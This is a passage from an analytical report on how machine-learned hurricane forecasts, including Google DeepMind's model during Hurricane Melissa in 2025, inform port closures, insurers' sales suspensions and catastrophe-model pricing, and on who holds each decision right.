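The wording varies slightly by port. Miami's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, refers to tropical-storm-force wind, which also begins at 39 mph. All these definitions rely on official weather advisories. Terminal managers can see Google's forecasts on a public website, but those forecasts affect a port's condition only if they change the official forecast.

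The Captain still has some discretion. *Heavy Weather Information and Precautions*, a set of Coast Guard slides by Rudick, explains that the Captain sets a condition when he or she considers it necessary, based on the time left until gales arrive. At Whiskey, the Coast Guard also convenes a conference of port users, and a ship that wants to ride out the storm at its berth must submit a checklist. The legal basis is the Coast Guard's power to create safety zones. The U.S. Coast Guard (2023) proposed such a zone for Virginia, which would cover severe winter storms as well as hurricanes and would set out duties for ships and port businesses before a storm and during the recovery.

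Other people make their own decisions before the Captain closes the port. A terminal operator can stop its cranes and tie them down. Harbour pilots, who guide ships through the channel, can stop boarding ships once the sea at the entrance is too rough. This closes the port to most large vessels, whatever its official condition. The master of each ship decides whether it is safe to sail.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else from stopping a ship's master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety at sea. An owner who wants to finish loading therefore can't lawfully keep the ship in port when the master judges that it must leave before the storm. The rule mainly guards against commercial pressure. It doesn't allow the master to use a harbour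 that the Captain of the Port has closed, and it doesn't settle whether the master was careful enough, a question that courts have considered since the case of the tug T.J. Hooper in the 1930s.

The five decision rights are divided as follows:

1. Choose the model. The Hurricane Center decides which models its forecasters consult and which ones go into its consensus forecasts. Google decides when and how to change its own model.
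2. Set the threshold. The Coast Guard sets it, at gale-force wind within 72, 48, 24 or 12 hours.
3. Order the action. The Captain of the Port closes the harbour. Terminal operators give the orders on their own quays, and masters on their ships.
4. Override the forecast. The Center's forecaster can depart from any model, and the Captain can use discretion over when to set a condition. Terminal operators, pilots and masters can stop work earlier than the Captain requires.
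5. Review the decision. The Center publishes its forecast errors every year. Anyone directly affected by a Captain's order can ask the Captain to reconsider it and then appeal to the Coast Guard's district commander, though the storm will usually have passed by then.

Terminal operators, pilots and masters can be more cautious than the Captain but not less. If each adds a few hours for safety, the port will stop work well before it would need to under the official forecast.

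### How forecasters weighed the models for Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and then hardly moved for days. On the morning of the 22nd, forecasts differed on whether it would turn northeast towards Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, or stay to the west. The GFS predicted the turn, as it had for days. The DeepMind ensemble's average track also went northeast, and many of its 50 forecasts crossed Hispaniola. ECMWF's model and most of the others predicted that the storm would move slowly north-northwest and then turn west.

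The models' forecasts differed because they simulated the storm's structure differently. According to another National Hurricane Center discussion that afternoon, a tall storm with aligned upper and lower parts would follow the high-level winds northeast, while a shallow, tilted one would not. A reconnaissance aircraft had found that Melissa was still tilted.

The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, therefore favoured the slower, more westerly track. He placed it slightly east of ECMWF's "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid", he wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025). (GDMI is the Center's label for the DeepMind average.) His forecast for the morning of the 27th put Melissa south of Jamaica, within about 20 nautical miles of the position the Center gave for the same hour in its forecast three days later. The DeepMind average had pointed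 the wrong way, and Papin, who had independent evidence from the aircraft, was right to give it only partial weight.

On the 23rd the DeepMind average moved abruptly from the northeast side of the range of models to the southwest side, close to ECMWF's forecast, while the two HAFS models moved in the opposite direction. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin moved the official track only slightly south, blending HCCA with the DeepMind forecast. He was bolder about the storm's strength, forecasting that its winds would rise from 40 knots to 125 knots, in Category 4. All 50 DeepMind forecasts showed Melissa becoming at least a Category 3 hurricane, and several HAFS and other regional forecasts were even stronger.

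These discussions show that the DeepMind average track was still heading northeast six days before landfall, which qualifies some later accounts of the model's success. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a week before landfall, when other models disagreed, Google's had accurately predicted Melissa's path and its Category 5 strength. Google makes a more modest claim, that the model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, about when the average track shifted.

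Google also reports that the model's confidence rose to nearly 100% three days ahead. In his discussions on the 25th, about three days before landfall, Papin still counted roughly 40 of the 50 forecasts reaching Category 5. Google may have calculated its percentage differently, for example from a later run or only from forecasts that crossed Jamaica.

The Center itself took longer to forecast Category 5. At 11 a.m. on the 25th, Melissa was still a tropical storm with 60-knot winds. Papin predicted a peak of 135 knots, at the top of Category 4. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), he noted the 40 DeepMind forecasts of Category 5 but wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". A small change in the track could bring the storm over Jamaica's mountains sooner and weaken it.

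By 5 p.m. Papin had changed his mind, and he raised the predicted peak winds to 140 knots in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025). The share of DeepMind forecasts reaching Category 5 was the same as in the morning, but satellites and radar now showed an eye forming, the forecast tracks had moved closer together, and the latest HAFS-A run also reached Category 5.

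The Center had never before forecast that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5. But the new forecast differed from the morning's by only five knots, and Papin pointed out that a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall would have much the same effects. Jamaica had been told two days earlier to rush its preparations.

Melissa struck western Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, 20 knots above the peak Papin had forecast. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives preliminary figures of 45 deaths in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti and $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica. The storm also triggered a payment from Jamaica's catastrophe bond. The official track forecast issued four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. Over the whole storm, Reinhart rates the DeepMind average as equal to or slightly better than the official forecast for track. The official intensity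 forecasts had smaller errors than those of every model up to four days ahead.

The human forecasters resisted the model when it had the wrong track for Melissa, and they predicted the storm's strength more accurately than it did. But they also relied on it heavily, and without it they might have been slower to predict such a strong hurricane when Melissa was still a weak storm. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) credits the model with giving them the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts.

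### Did the forecasters improve on the model?

One storm isn't enough to show whether human review improves the forecasts, and published statements about the 2025 season conflict. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model when judged over many storms. But Local 10 reported that the DeepMind model was ahead of the official track forecast in preliminary scores from James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the Center.

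The Center's annual review compares the official forecast and the DeepMind average on the same set of 2025 forecasts. Each cell below gives the official forecast's average error first and the DeepMind model's second, with the smaller in bold. Track errors are in nautical miles and intensity errors in knots.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific track | Eastern Pacific intensity |
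|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / **19.6** | **6.1** / 7.1 | **18.0** / 18.3 | **5.4** / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / **26.4** | **9.3** / 9.4 | **27.3** / 27.5 | **7.9** / 8.6 |
| 36 | 41.9 / **34.8** | 11.7 / **11.2** | 35.2 / **34.5** | **9.3** / 10.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 / **41.4** | 13.1 / **12.3** | 41.1 / **38.7** | **10.3** / 11.5 |
| 60 | 62.2 / **50.8** | 14.1 / **13.5** | 46.7 / **42.0** | **10.1** / 12.8 |
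| 72 | 81.4 / **66.5** | 14.6 / 14.6 | 52.6 / **45.3** | **10.5** / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / **111.7** | **17.2** / 17.3 | 77.8 / **56.7** | **14.5** / 15.9 |
| 120 | **168.5** / 173.1 | **20.4** / 21.9 | 111.9 / **87.3** | **14.2** / 16.7 |

Franklin was right about track forecasts. In the Atlantic, the DeepMind model had smaller errors than the official forecast from 12 hours to four days ahead, and larger errors only at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the model was better from 36 hours onwards. Intensity forecasts from the two were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, but the official ones were better at every range in the eastern Pacific. Hogsett's statement may be true over several years, but it isn't true of track forecasts in 2025.

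Google says the Center found Google's model to be the best individual model for both track and intensity, based on an average over both oceans. In the eastern Pacific, though, physics-based regional models were better at predicting intensity 60 hours or more ahead.

The Center's review describes the DeepMind model's lead in Atlantic track forecasts up to 72 hours as slight. From 24 to 72 hours, however, its errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official ones. The description probably reflects the way the Center plots its results, as skill relative to a simple baseline that knows only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved:

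skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

At 72 hours the average error was 293.5 nautical miles for the baseline, 81 for the official forecast and 67 for the DeepMind model. Relative to the baseline, the official forecast had a skill of 72% and the DeepMind model 77%. That difference of five percentage points corresponds to 14 nautical miles of average error.

The official forecasters could see the DeepMind forecast in all of these cases. If they had copied its track, their average error in the Atlantic would have been smaller at every range up to four days. Their changes and blends therefore made the track worse on average, even though Papin's decision on 22 October improved it.

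The forecasters may still have acted reasonably. The model was new and wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, and nobody could have known in June that it would finish the season as the best guide to track. Although the forecasters didn't beat the new model, they did better than HCCA at every range up to four days in the Atlantic. HCCA is one of their most trusted consensus forecasts, and they would probably have relied on it otherwise.

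The official forecasts had a clearer advantage when storms strengthened rapidly, which is when a port has the least time to recover from a poor forecast. Rapid strengthening means that a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) found in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the official forecasts predicted a larger share of these episodes in 2025 than any model available in real time, including DeepMind's, and scored better on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

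The results come from a single season, and the five-day Atlantic comparison uses only 59 forecasts. The forecasts for each storm also overlap, because the Center makes a new one every six hours, so a few difficult storms could change the five-day ranking. The consistent lead in Atlantic tracks from one to three days ahead and the longer-range lead in the Pacific are harder to dismiss.

Papin forecast Melissa and helped write the review. The Center evaluates its own forecasts, but it uses fixed definitions and publishes results in which an outside model did better than its own forecasters. Franklin, who had left the Center, provided another check with a preliminary analysis.

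Before the 2026 season, the Center planned to reconsider which models go into its consensus forecasts. Adding the DeepMind model would probably improve them, but it would also give the model more influence than a forecaster might notice. If a consensus forecast such as HCCA already includes the DeepMind forecast, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Cangialosi and colleagues report that forecasts from some machine-learned models did not always arrive in time in 2025. Forecasters who come to rely on such a model from a private supplier need to stay practised at working without it.

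### What the errors mean for a port

The Captain of the Port needs to know when gales will reach the harbour, which depends on the storm's path, its speed and how far its gales extend. The storm's peak strength matters much less, since a port reaches condition Yankee when gales are 24 hours away, whether the storm is in Category 1 or Category 5. The DeepMind model's most celebrated achievement, predicting Melissa's extreme strength, would have had little effect on when a port closed. It could have changed how thoroughly the port prepared, for example whether it let any ships stay.

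By a rough calculation, the DeepMind model's smaller track errors would improve the timing of the port's closure to inbound ships by about half an hour on average. The calculation assumes that a storm approaches at 10 knots and that the whole error lies along its path, so that it arrives early or late. At 24 hours, when that closure happens, the official forecast's average Atlantic error would make the predicted arrival wrong by 3.1 hours, and the DeepMind model's by 2.6 hours. At 72 hours, the errors would be 8.1 and 6.7 hours.

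Slow storms are much harder to time. On the afternoon of 25 October, Melissa was moving at 3 knots. At that speed, even the official forecast's average 24-hour error of 31 nautical miles equals about ten hours of travel.

The Coast Guard's rules don't apply in Jamaica, but the Center's forecasts show what they would have required at Kingston, the island's main port.

| Forecast | What it indicated for Jamaica | Matching port condition |
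|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 22 October, 11 a.m. | Tropical storm watch, normally about 48 hours before strong wind | X-Ray |
| Thursday 23 October, 5 p.m. | Strong wind could begin on Friday or Saturday | Yankee if by Friday afternoon, otherwise X-Ray |
| Saturday 25 October, 11 a.m. | Damaging wind to begin that night | Zulu |
| Saturday 25 October, 5 p.m. | Damaging wind still expected to begin that night | Zulu |

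On Thursday evening, a Captain at Kingston would have had to choose between turning inbound ships away at once, to prepare for wind on Friday, and planning for the later estimate, which would have kept the port open for about another day. The storm's centre didn't reach the island until Tuesday, so closing on Thursday evening would have shut the port to inbound ships for more than four and a half days before landfall.

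This timetable doesn't record what Kingston's port did. A review of a real closure would need the hour of each order, the hour gales reached the harbour and the cost of the lost trade. It would also need the forecast the Captain had at the time, because later forecasts make the choice look easier than it was.

Cangialosi and colleagues also report that the official forecasts of how far strong winds extend were better than those of a consensus model, but they give no comparable score for the DeepMind model. A port closes when the outer gales arrive, which may be a day before the storm's centre, so its managers can't tell from the track scores alone which forecast would time a closure better.

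The Center's map of a storm's probable path has a similar limitation. It shows a cone made of circles, each sized to contain the storm's centre in two-thirds of past forecasts. A port outside the cone can still have gales, and the centre falls outside a given circle about one time in three. The Center reduced most of the Atlantic circles for 2026 by up to 8% because its recent forecasts had been more accurate. A port manager who prepares only when the port is inside the cone would therefore prepare slightly less often.

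The port conditions don't specify a probability either. They apply when the Weather Service predicts gales within a certain time, but gales forecast to arrive in 30 hours have some chance of arriving in 20. In an invented example, closing six hours earlier costs a port $500,000, and being caught with ships at the quay costs it $50m. The cost–loss ratio is 1%, so the port should close early if the chance of gales arriving in those six hours is above 1%.

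To estimate a 1% chance, the port would need to know how often the forecast is badly wrong, and an average error is little help with that. Fifty DeepMind forecasts are too few to estimate that frequency by simple counting. A model with a smaller average error would justify closing later only if it also made very early arrivals less likely.

The Captain probably leans towards caution in any case, because terminals, shipping companies and cargo owners bear most of the cost of an unnecessary closure, while the Captain would have to answer for a ship that sank in the channel. Unlike PG&E's Officer-in-Charge, the Captain doesn't work for a company that storm damage could ruin, but also doesn't have to publish a comparison of the costs of closing the port and keeping it open.

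Businesses that plan around a closure also need a forecast that doesn't change sharply every six hours. If the forecast moves towards the port, away and back again, a terminal may send workers home, recall them and send them home again. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official track forecasts changed less from one issue to the next than those of several leading models. Their comparison doesn't include the DeepMind model. That model's forecast shifted suddenly on 23 October, while Papin moved the official track only slightly, which suggests that a forecaster's caution may help a port even when it increases the average error.

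### Forecasts that a port uses directly

When no hurricane threatens, a port can use forecasts of wind, waves and water level to decide whether a ship can berth safely, when cranes must stop and how heavily a ship can be loaded. It doesn't have to wait for a Coast Guard order. A machine-learned model could supply any of these forecasts, and the port or its contractor, rather than the Hurricane Center, would choose the model. Scores for hurricane track forecasts don't show how well such a model works at a particular quay.

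Loading provides a simple example, again invented. A channel is 15 metres deep at low tide, and a machine-learned model forecasts that the water will be 1.2 metres higher when a ship arrives. The ship extends 14.5 metres below the surface. It will sink another 0.6 metres because of its speed, and waves could push it down by 0.5 metres. The expected gap between the ship and the bottom is

15 + 1.2 − 14.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.6 metres.

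If the port requires at least 0.5 metres of water under the keel and the calculated clearance is 0.6 metres, the ship may enter. But if the water is 20 centimetres lower than forecast, the clearance falls to 0.4 metres. Only the water level in this calculation is machine-learned, and an error in the depth survey or the wave estimate would have the same effect. To find out which part was wrong, a reviewer would need the original forecast, the tide gauge reading and the ship's actual draught.

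The port authority would normally set the required gap, and its harbour master could refuse entry even when the calculation allows it. The pilot could decline to bring the ship in, and the ship's master could wait for more water. Crane work would depend more on the terminal operator, who can stop the cranes when a gust arrives that the forecast missed. As with hurricanes, these people should be free to be more cautious than the model. Allowing someone to be less cautious is riskier, so a port that permits it should name who may do it and require a written reason.

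## How insurers suspend sales and set prices

When a hurricane approaches, insurers stop selling policies for a few days, based on the forecast for that storm. To set prices for the coming year, they need to know how often damaging storms of every kind occur, which a forecast of a single storm can't show. Machine-learned weather models influence the suspension of sales mostly through the official forecast. In pricing, insurers and their suppliers are starting to use the models directly, because they can simulate storms that have never happened with little computing power.

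### How a storm stops sales

At 11:01 a.m. on 27 September 2025, Citizens Property Insurance stopped its agents from selling policies anywhere in Florida because of Tropical Depression Nine. Florida created Citizens to insure people who can't find affordable private cover. The company's rule, set out in its *Citizens Is Under Binding Suspension* (2025), bars agents from committing it to new or increased coverage once the National Weather Service has issued a tropical storm or hurricane watch or warning for any part of the state, whatever the policy's start date.

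Under Citizens' rule, a watch for a few islands in the Keys stops sales in Pensacola, at the other end of Florida. The rule doesn't specify a probability or wind speed, and Citizens can apply it without a weather model. Machine learning is involved only in the guidance that the Hurricane Center's forecasters have consulted since 2025.

Citizens itself lifts the suspension by notifying its agents. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Citizens stopped sales statewide for Hurricane Rafael on Monday 4 November 2024 and resumed them at 7:15 a.m. that Thursday, after the storm turned towards Mexico.

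The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures property on the Texas coast, suspends sales when the Weather Service has designated a storm as a hurricane and the storm is in the Gulf or inside a fixed boundary at 80° west and 20° north. It doesn't use a forecast to make this decision. Ending the suspension takes more judgement, because TWIA's General Manager must determine that the storm no longer threatens property anywhere in TWIA's area. Sales then resume just after midnight.

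Private insurers often give themselves more discretion over when to suspend sales. USLI's *Binding Prohibition Lifted* (2024) shows that the company stopped selling new property policies in Florida before Hurricane Milton, though it still renewed existing ones, under a guideline against selling near "an imminent catastrophe". Chubb's *Underwriting Suspensions* (2016) mentions severe storms or an "increased threat of loss" without tying either to a public warning. Insurers with rules like these could suspend sales based on a private machine-learned forecast without changing their rules. Private insurers' rules also cover more Florida homes than before. WLRN's *Citizens' policyholders will also have to get private flood insurance* (2026) reports that Citizens has about 200,000 policies, down from 1.4 million in 2023.

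Maryland allows insurers less freedom. An insurer there must first file a protocol naming the events that will start and end a suspension, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Temporary Property and Casualty Moratoriums*. A suspension for an approaching storm generally can't take effect until the Weather Service has issued a watch, warning or advisory, under the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Moratorium Protocol*. The insurer must also design the protocol to disrupt business as little as reasonably possible.

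### Why insurers stop, and why they wait for a public warning

Insurers suspend sales mainly because of adverse selection, the tendency of people to buy insurance when they know they are likely to claim. Suppose a hurricane has an 8% chance of hitting a town and would cause an average insured loss of $50,000 per house. The expected claim from the storm is $4,000 per house. If a year's premium is $2,400, anyone who buys now gains $1,600 on average at the insurer's expense, and anyone who cancels after the storm for a partial refund gains more. Kin, a Florida insurer, says in its customer guide *What is an insurance moratorium?* that it suspends sales because people buy and cancel policies based on the forecast. Citizens' spokesman, Michael Peltier, gave a practical reason in the Miami Herald's *About to buy a home in Florida?* (2022): "There is no time to do your due diligence."

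Insurers wait for a public warning before they stop selling, even though it comes only about two days before strong wind. The warning has a recorded time, so the insurer, the agent and a court can all check whether a customer applied before it. Every agent in the state can also learn of it at once. An insurer that relied on a private forecast would have to prove what the forecast showed and when, and a refused customer could suspect that the company had decided not to insure their street.

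The five decision rights are divided as follows:

1. Choose the model. The Hurricane Center chooses the models behind the watch or warning. A private insurer with a looser rule can choose its own.
2. Set the threshold. Citizens sets it for its own sales. Maryland limits what insurers may choose, and a state-approved plan fixes TWIA's.
3. Order the action. The insurer suspends sales, and its agents must comply.
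4. Override the forecast. Citizens' agents have no discretion to sell once a watch is out. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can make exceptions.
5. Review the decision. State insurance regulators can examine how an insurer applied its rule, and Maryland's can compare it with the protocol on file.

The Texas commissioner used that power in August 2022, after a court had put the insurer Weston into liquidation. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association Emergency Rules* (2022), more than 23,000 Weston customers in TWIA's area were about to lose their cover at the peak of the hurricane season. If a hurricane had entered the Gulf that week, TWIA would have had to turn them away. The commissioner exempted them from the suspension, let TWIA backdate their policies and required it to offer them 90 days before the first payment was due. The suspension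 is meant to stop people from exploiting a forecast, which these customers weren't trying to do.

### What an earlier forecast would change

Google's cyclone model makes forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and anyone can look at them. According to Reinsurance News, the broker Gallagher Re credits machine-learned models with adding several days of confidence to Atlantic track forecasts, though it found them less skilful at predicting intensity and rain. Homeowners could already see the Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts and buy a policy before Citizens stopped selling, but a more reliable long-range forecast would make that opportunity more valuable.

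The 2025 results don't support suspending sales five days ahead on the machine-learned forecast alone, because the DeepMind model was slightly worse than the official Atlantic track forecast at that range. Six days ahead, the model's average track for Melissa pointed to the wrong island.

Earlier suspensions would also last longer and happen more often, because many more storms have some chance of reaching Florida in five days than in two. They would hurt honest buyers who need a mortgage, since those buyers can't complete a home purchase without insurance. Before Hurricane Ian, a mortgage broker told the Miami Herald that the pause would affect about 10% of buyers across the state. Buyers who pay cash can go ahead without cover. Stopping sales costs an insurer little more than a few days' new business, so its cost–loss ratio is low and it has reason to stop early unless a rule prevents it.

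Flood insurers use a waiting period to stop people from buying cover just before a storm, so they don't need a forecast to decide when to suspend sales. A new policy usually takes 30 days to start, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Too late to buy flood coverage for Hurricane Ian* explains. With that wait, a customer who buys after seeing a storm in a 15-day forecast won't be covered when it arrives. The federal flood programme waives the wait for cover that a lender requires for a new mortgage, which protects most home buyers. If machine-learned forecasts do bring a rush of late customers, a similar wait for wind cover would be simpler than arguing over whose forecast should count.

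### From simulated storms to a premium

An insurer can't price hurricane insurance by averaging its past claims, because the worst storms may come less than once in a century. It instead uses a catastrophe model, which is a type of impact model. Specialist companies usually build these models, which work in five steps.

1. The modeller simulates thousands of years of storms, each with a path, a strength and a frequency.
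2. For each storm, the model calculates the local hazard, such as the peak gust at a particular house.
3. A damage curve converts the gust into a repair cost, depending on the roof, the age of the building and so on.
4. The model applies the policy's terms, mainly the deductible (the part of each loss that the owner pays) and the limit.
5. It adds up the insurer's payments and divides by the number of simulated years. The result is the average annual loss.

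The following invented figures are for a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild and is insured with an $8,000 deductible. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of the 10,000 simulated years has at most one damaging storm.

| Peak gust | Years out of 10,000 | Damage | Insurer pays per storm | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 mph | 400 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 110 mph | 150 | $32,000 | $24,000 | $360 |
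| 130 mph | 40 | $100,000 | $92,000 | $368 |
| 150 mph | 10 | $240,000 | $232,000 | $232 |
| Total | | | | $960 |

The insurer then adds its other costs. Suppose that reinsurance, the cover it buys for its own largest losses, costs $340 for this house, and that commission, tax, expenses and profit take 20% of the premium. The hurricane part of the premium is

(960 + 340) / (1 − 0.20) = $1,625.

Storms that occur once in 1,000 years account for nearly a quarter of the average loss. If the modeller decided they were twice as frequent, the average loss would rise to $1,192 and the premium to $1,915, even if reinsurance cost no more. Homeowners could not tell from experience which estimate of their frequency was right.

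A good forecast of one hurricane is little help in setting prices. The Insurance Institute of Canada's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026) calls the early prediction of Hurricane Melissa "a risk pricing story", because catastrophe models have underestimated how often storms strengthen rapidly. But the 2025 season tested forecasts that started from existing storms, not whether a machine-learned model produces the right number of rapidly strengthening storms over 10,000 simulated years.

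### Where machine learning enters the price

The French insurer AXA has tried to use a machine-learned weather model to simulate hurricanes. NVIDIA's *Spotlight* describes the work, in which AXA runs a later version of FourCastNet on Nvidia's software. To build artificial hurricane seasons, AXA starts six-week simulations at two-week intervals from the weather of various years. It discards the first week, to let each simulation drift away from the real weather, and records the hurricanes that form in the next four.

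Machine-learned models appeal to insurers because they are fast. Nvidia says one of its chips can simulate a year in 12.8 minutes, compared with an hour on 1,000 computer nodes for ECMWF's physics-based model. At that rate, one chip would take about 89 days to simulate 10,000 years, and 100 chips would take less than a day. Older catastrophe models also contain thousands of years, but they produce them by statistically varying past storms. Nvidia argues that this method can't show how one hurricane affects the chance of another, or produce entirely new kinds of season.

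Simulating more years reduces the effect of chance. In the example, only ten years had the strongest gusts, and another run could easily have had seven or thirteen, which would move the average loss by about $70 either way. With 100,000 years, it would typically vary by about $23.

Simulating more years makes the price more precise, but it can't correct a model whose storms are too weak. AXA's simulations of Hurricane Milton followed the storm's track but somewhat underestimated the wind, and its simulated seasons still needed a correction for wind near the ground. If a model produced 130 mph winds in the example's ten 150 mph years, the average loss would fall to $820 and the premium to $1,450.

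Sun and colleagues found that storms in FourCastNet barely strengthened beyond those in the training data. In an essay for actuaries, Nguyen concludes from this and similar studies that insurers should use machine learning for ordinary conditions and physics-based models for rare extremes. That is a sensible default, but it limits the savings because rare extremes are what insurers most need to simulate. AXA describes its work as research, and neither AXA nor Nvidia claims that the work sets the price of any policy.

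Other companies use machine learning at different steps:

- JBA Risk Management, a flood modeller, uses the same Nvidia tools to simulate winters over the river Elbe. Flood records often cover less than 50 years, according to NVIDIA.
- Fathom, which belongs to the reinsurer Swiss Re, trained an image-generating type of network on about 1,000 years of climate simulations and had it produce tens of thousands more. A second network sharpens the results from squares of 100 km to 10 km.
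- Verisk, one of the largest modellers, uses generative AI to simulate extreme wind and rain together. Verisk's *AI in Catastrophe Modeling* says the company also uses AI to predict how wildfires spread and how much damage individual buildings suffer.
- Moody's uses AI on satellite images after a disaster to estimate insured losses, which isn't a weather forecast at all.
- ZestyAI sells a machine-learned model of damage from hail and other severe storms that takes account of each building and its roof. Texas approved it, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

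The details on Fathom and Moody's come from The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. In it, Fathom's scientific director, Oliver Wing, warned that these techniques can produce "absolute slop", meaning weather that looks plausible but breaks the laws of physics. Fathom's method is also limited because a flood that happens once in 1,000 years would appear about once in its training data, so the thousands of added years depend heavily on what the network inferred from a single example.

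*Gen AI and Its Implications for Weather and Climate Risk Management*, from the reinsurer Gen Re, also suggests that frequent ensemble forecasts that need little computing power could help insurers set aside money for claims and adjust the triggers of parametric cover while a storm is under way.

### Who decides on the price

The modeller chooses the storms, the damage curves and the software version. The insurer buys a licence, and its actuary decides which model to use, whether to average it with another and what to add for other costs. An underwriter decides which houses to accept and on what terms, within rules the insurer has filed with the state. The state regulator then reviews the price, and in some states must approve it before the insurer can charge it.

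American actuaries can't pass the responsibility to the modeller. In ASOP No. 38, its standard on catastrophe modelling, the Actuarial Standards Board expects an actuary to understand the basic workings of the model, judge whether it suits the purpose, check its results and decide how far to rely on the experts who built it. A more general standard, ASOP No. 56, covers other models. Both standards govern the actuary's conduct and don't certify models. The requirement to understand the model will be hard to meet with a machine-learned storm generator, since even its builders may not be able to explain why it produced a given hurricane.

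State regulators have also issued guidance on AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which they coordinate, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and many states have since issued their own versions. It expects insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy, and warns that regulators may ask to see the records. A catastrophe model with machine-learned parts would probably fall within it. But the bulletin contains no test of whether simulated storms are realistic. (The EU AI Act lists the pricing of life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, but not home insurance.)

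Florida tests models through the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts that the legislature created partly to settle disagreements among actuaries, according to *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*. The Commission must revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), and modellers submit their models for review against these standards. The first two models it accepted under its latest standards came from Karen Clark & Company (KCC) and Cotality, Insurance Journal reported. KCC had added two more years of hurricane data and revised its damage estimates for manufactured homes and outbuildings.

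The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepts a particular version of a model for a limited time. In one letter to Moody's, it accepted the company's hurricane model for residential rate filings only until 1 November 2025. New software around an accepted model also needs a check. In June 2025 Moody's asked the Commission to accept its version 25.0 on an updated platform. The acting chair reviewed the request with two members of the Commission's professional team, and the Commission found the update functionally equivalent to the accepted model. A port or utility that subscribes to a public weather model has no comparable protection when the agency that runs the model changes it.

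Until recently, California made home insurers base their estimates of catastrophe losses on at least 20 years of past claims, except for earthquakes, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of Proposed Action and Public Hearing*. An insurer therefore couldn't charge for a growing fire risk until it had paid the claims. In December 2024 the Department finalised rules that allow catastrophe models. In return, an insurer that uses one must list in its filing its commitments to write more policies, according to the Department's *In a California First, Commissioner Lara Announces Enforcement of Regulation*.

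A modeller can first ask for a review, called a Pre-Application Required Information Determination, which a state official, the Model Advisor, oversees. The Advisor can ask the modeller to run test cases, and the California Department of Insurance then specifies what information an insurer using the model must file. Verisk's wildfire model was the first to complete the review, in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025). Musselwhite (2025) reported in *CDI completes review of KCC US Wildfire Model* that KCC's model followed within days and that Mercury Insurance was preparing a homeowners' filing.

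California's review of these models is voluntary and determines what the insurer must disclose. The commissioner still has to judge the model when an insurer files a price, so the trade press overstated the result when it called these models "approved". If the modeller has skipped the review, the insurer must submit a long technical checklist with its filing, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Catastrophe Model Form*.

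| Decision right | Florida, hurricane prices | California, wildfire prices |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model | The insurer, from models the Commission has accepted | The insurer |
| Set the threshold (here, the test a model must pass) | The Commission, in its published standards | The commissioner, case by case |
| Order the action | The insurer files the price and the state reviews it | The insurer files the price and the commissioner must approve it |
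| Override the model | The state regulator, which can question the filing | The commissioner, who can reject the filing |
| Review the decision | The Commission, when an acceptance expires | The Department, with outsiders who join a model review |

### The dispute over secret models

Modellers sell licences, and a rival with a company's simulated storms and damage curves could copy years of work. California therefore requires every participant in a model review to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the modeller shares anything. The California Department of Insurance defends this in its *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) as a way to combine "rigorous public review" with protection for proprietary information. Anyone may apply to take part within five business days of the notice that a review has begun. A wildfire-safety community group and an insurance agency joined the review of Cotality's model,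 according to the department's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, argues that the secrecy is unlawful. Proposition 103, which California's voters passed in 1988, lets the public see any information that an insurer gives the commissioner for a rate review. In testimony in April, Consumer Watchdog (2024) said the state Supreme Court's decision in State Farm v. Garamendi confirmed that this rule has no exceptions. The group argues that moving the review of a model ahead of the filing, under non-disclosure agreements, would evade the rule.

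The Department's procedure keeps the required information confidential only until an insurer submits a complete rate application that relies on the model. The public should then be able to see the information behind an actual price, though a modeller can avoid this disclosure by keeping its model out of California's rate filings. The public can't follow the earlier argument over which information to require, and anything the Department doesn't require may never become public.

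In comments in September, Consumer Watchdog also complained that the procedure sets no uniform standards and doesn't require a modeller to prove its model reliable and unbiased before insurers use it. In December, it objected that the new process is separate from the rate approval that Proposition 103 requires, and gives too much authority to the Model Advisor. The Department can reply that its test cases check what a model does, and that the commissioner still rules on every filing. Even so, California judges models case by case, so outsiders can't see what a model had to satisfy, as they can from Florida's published standards.

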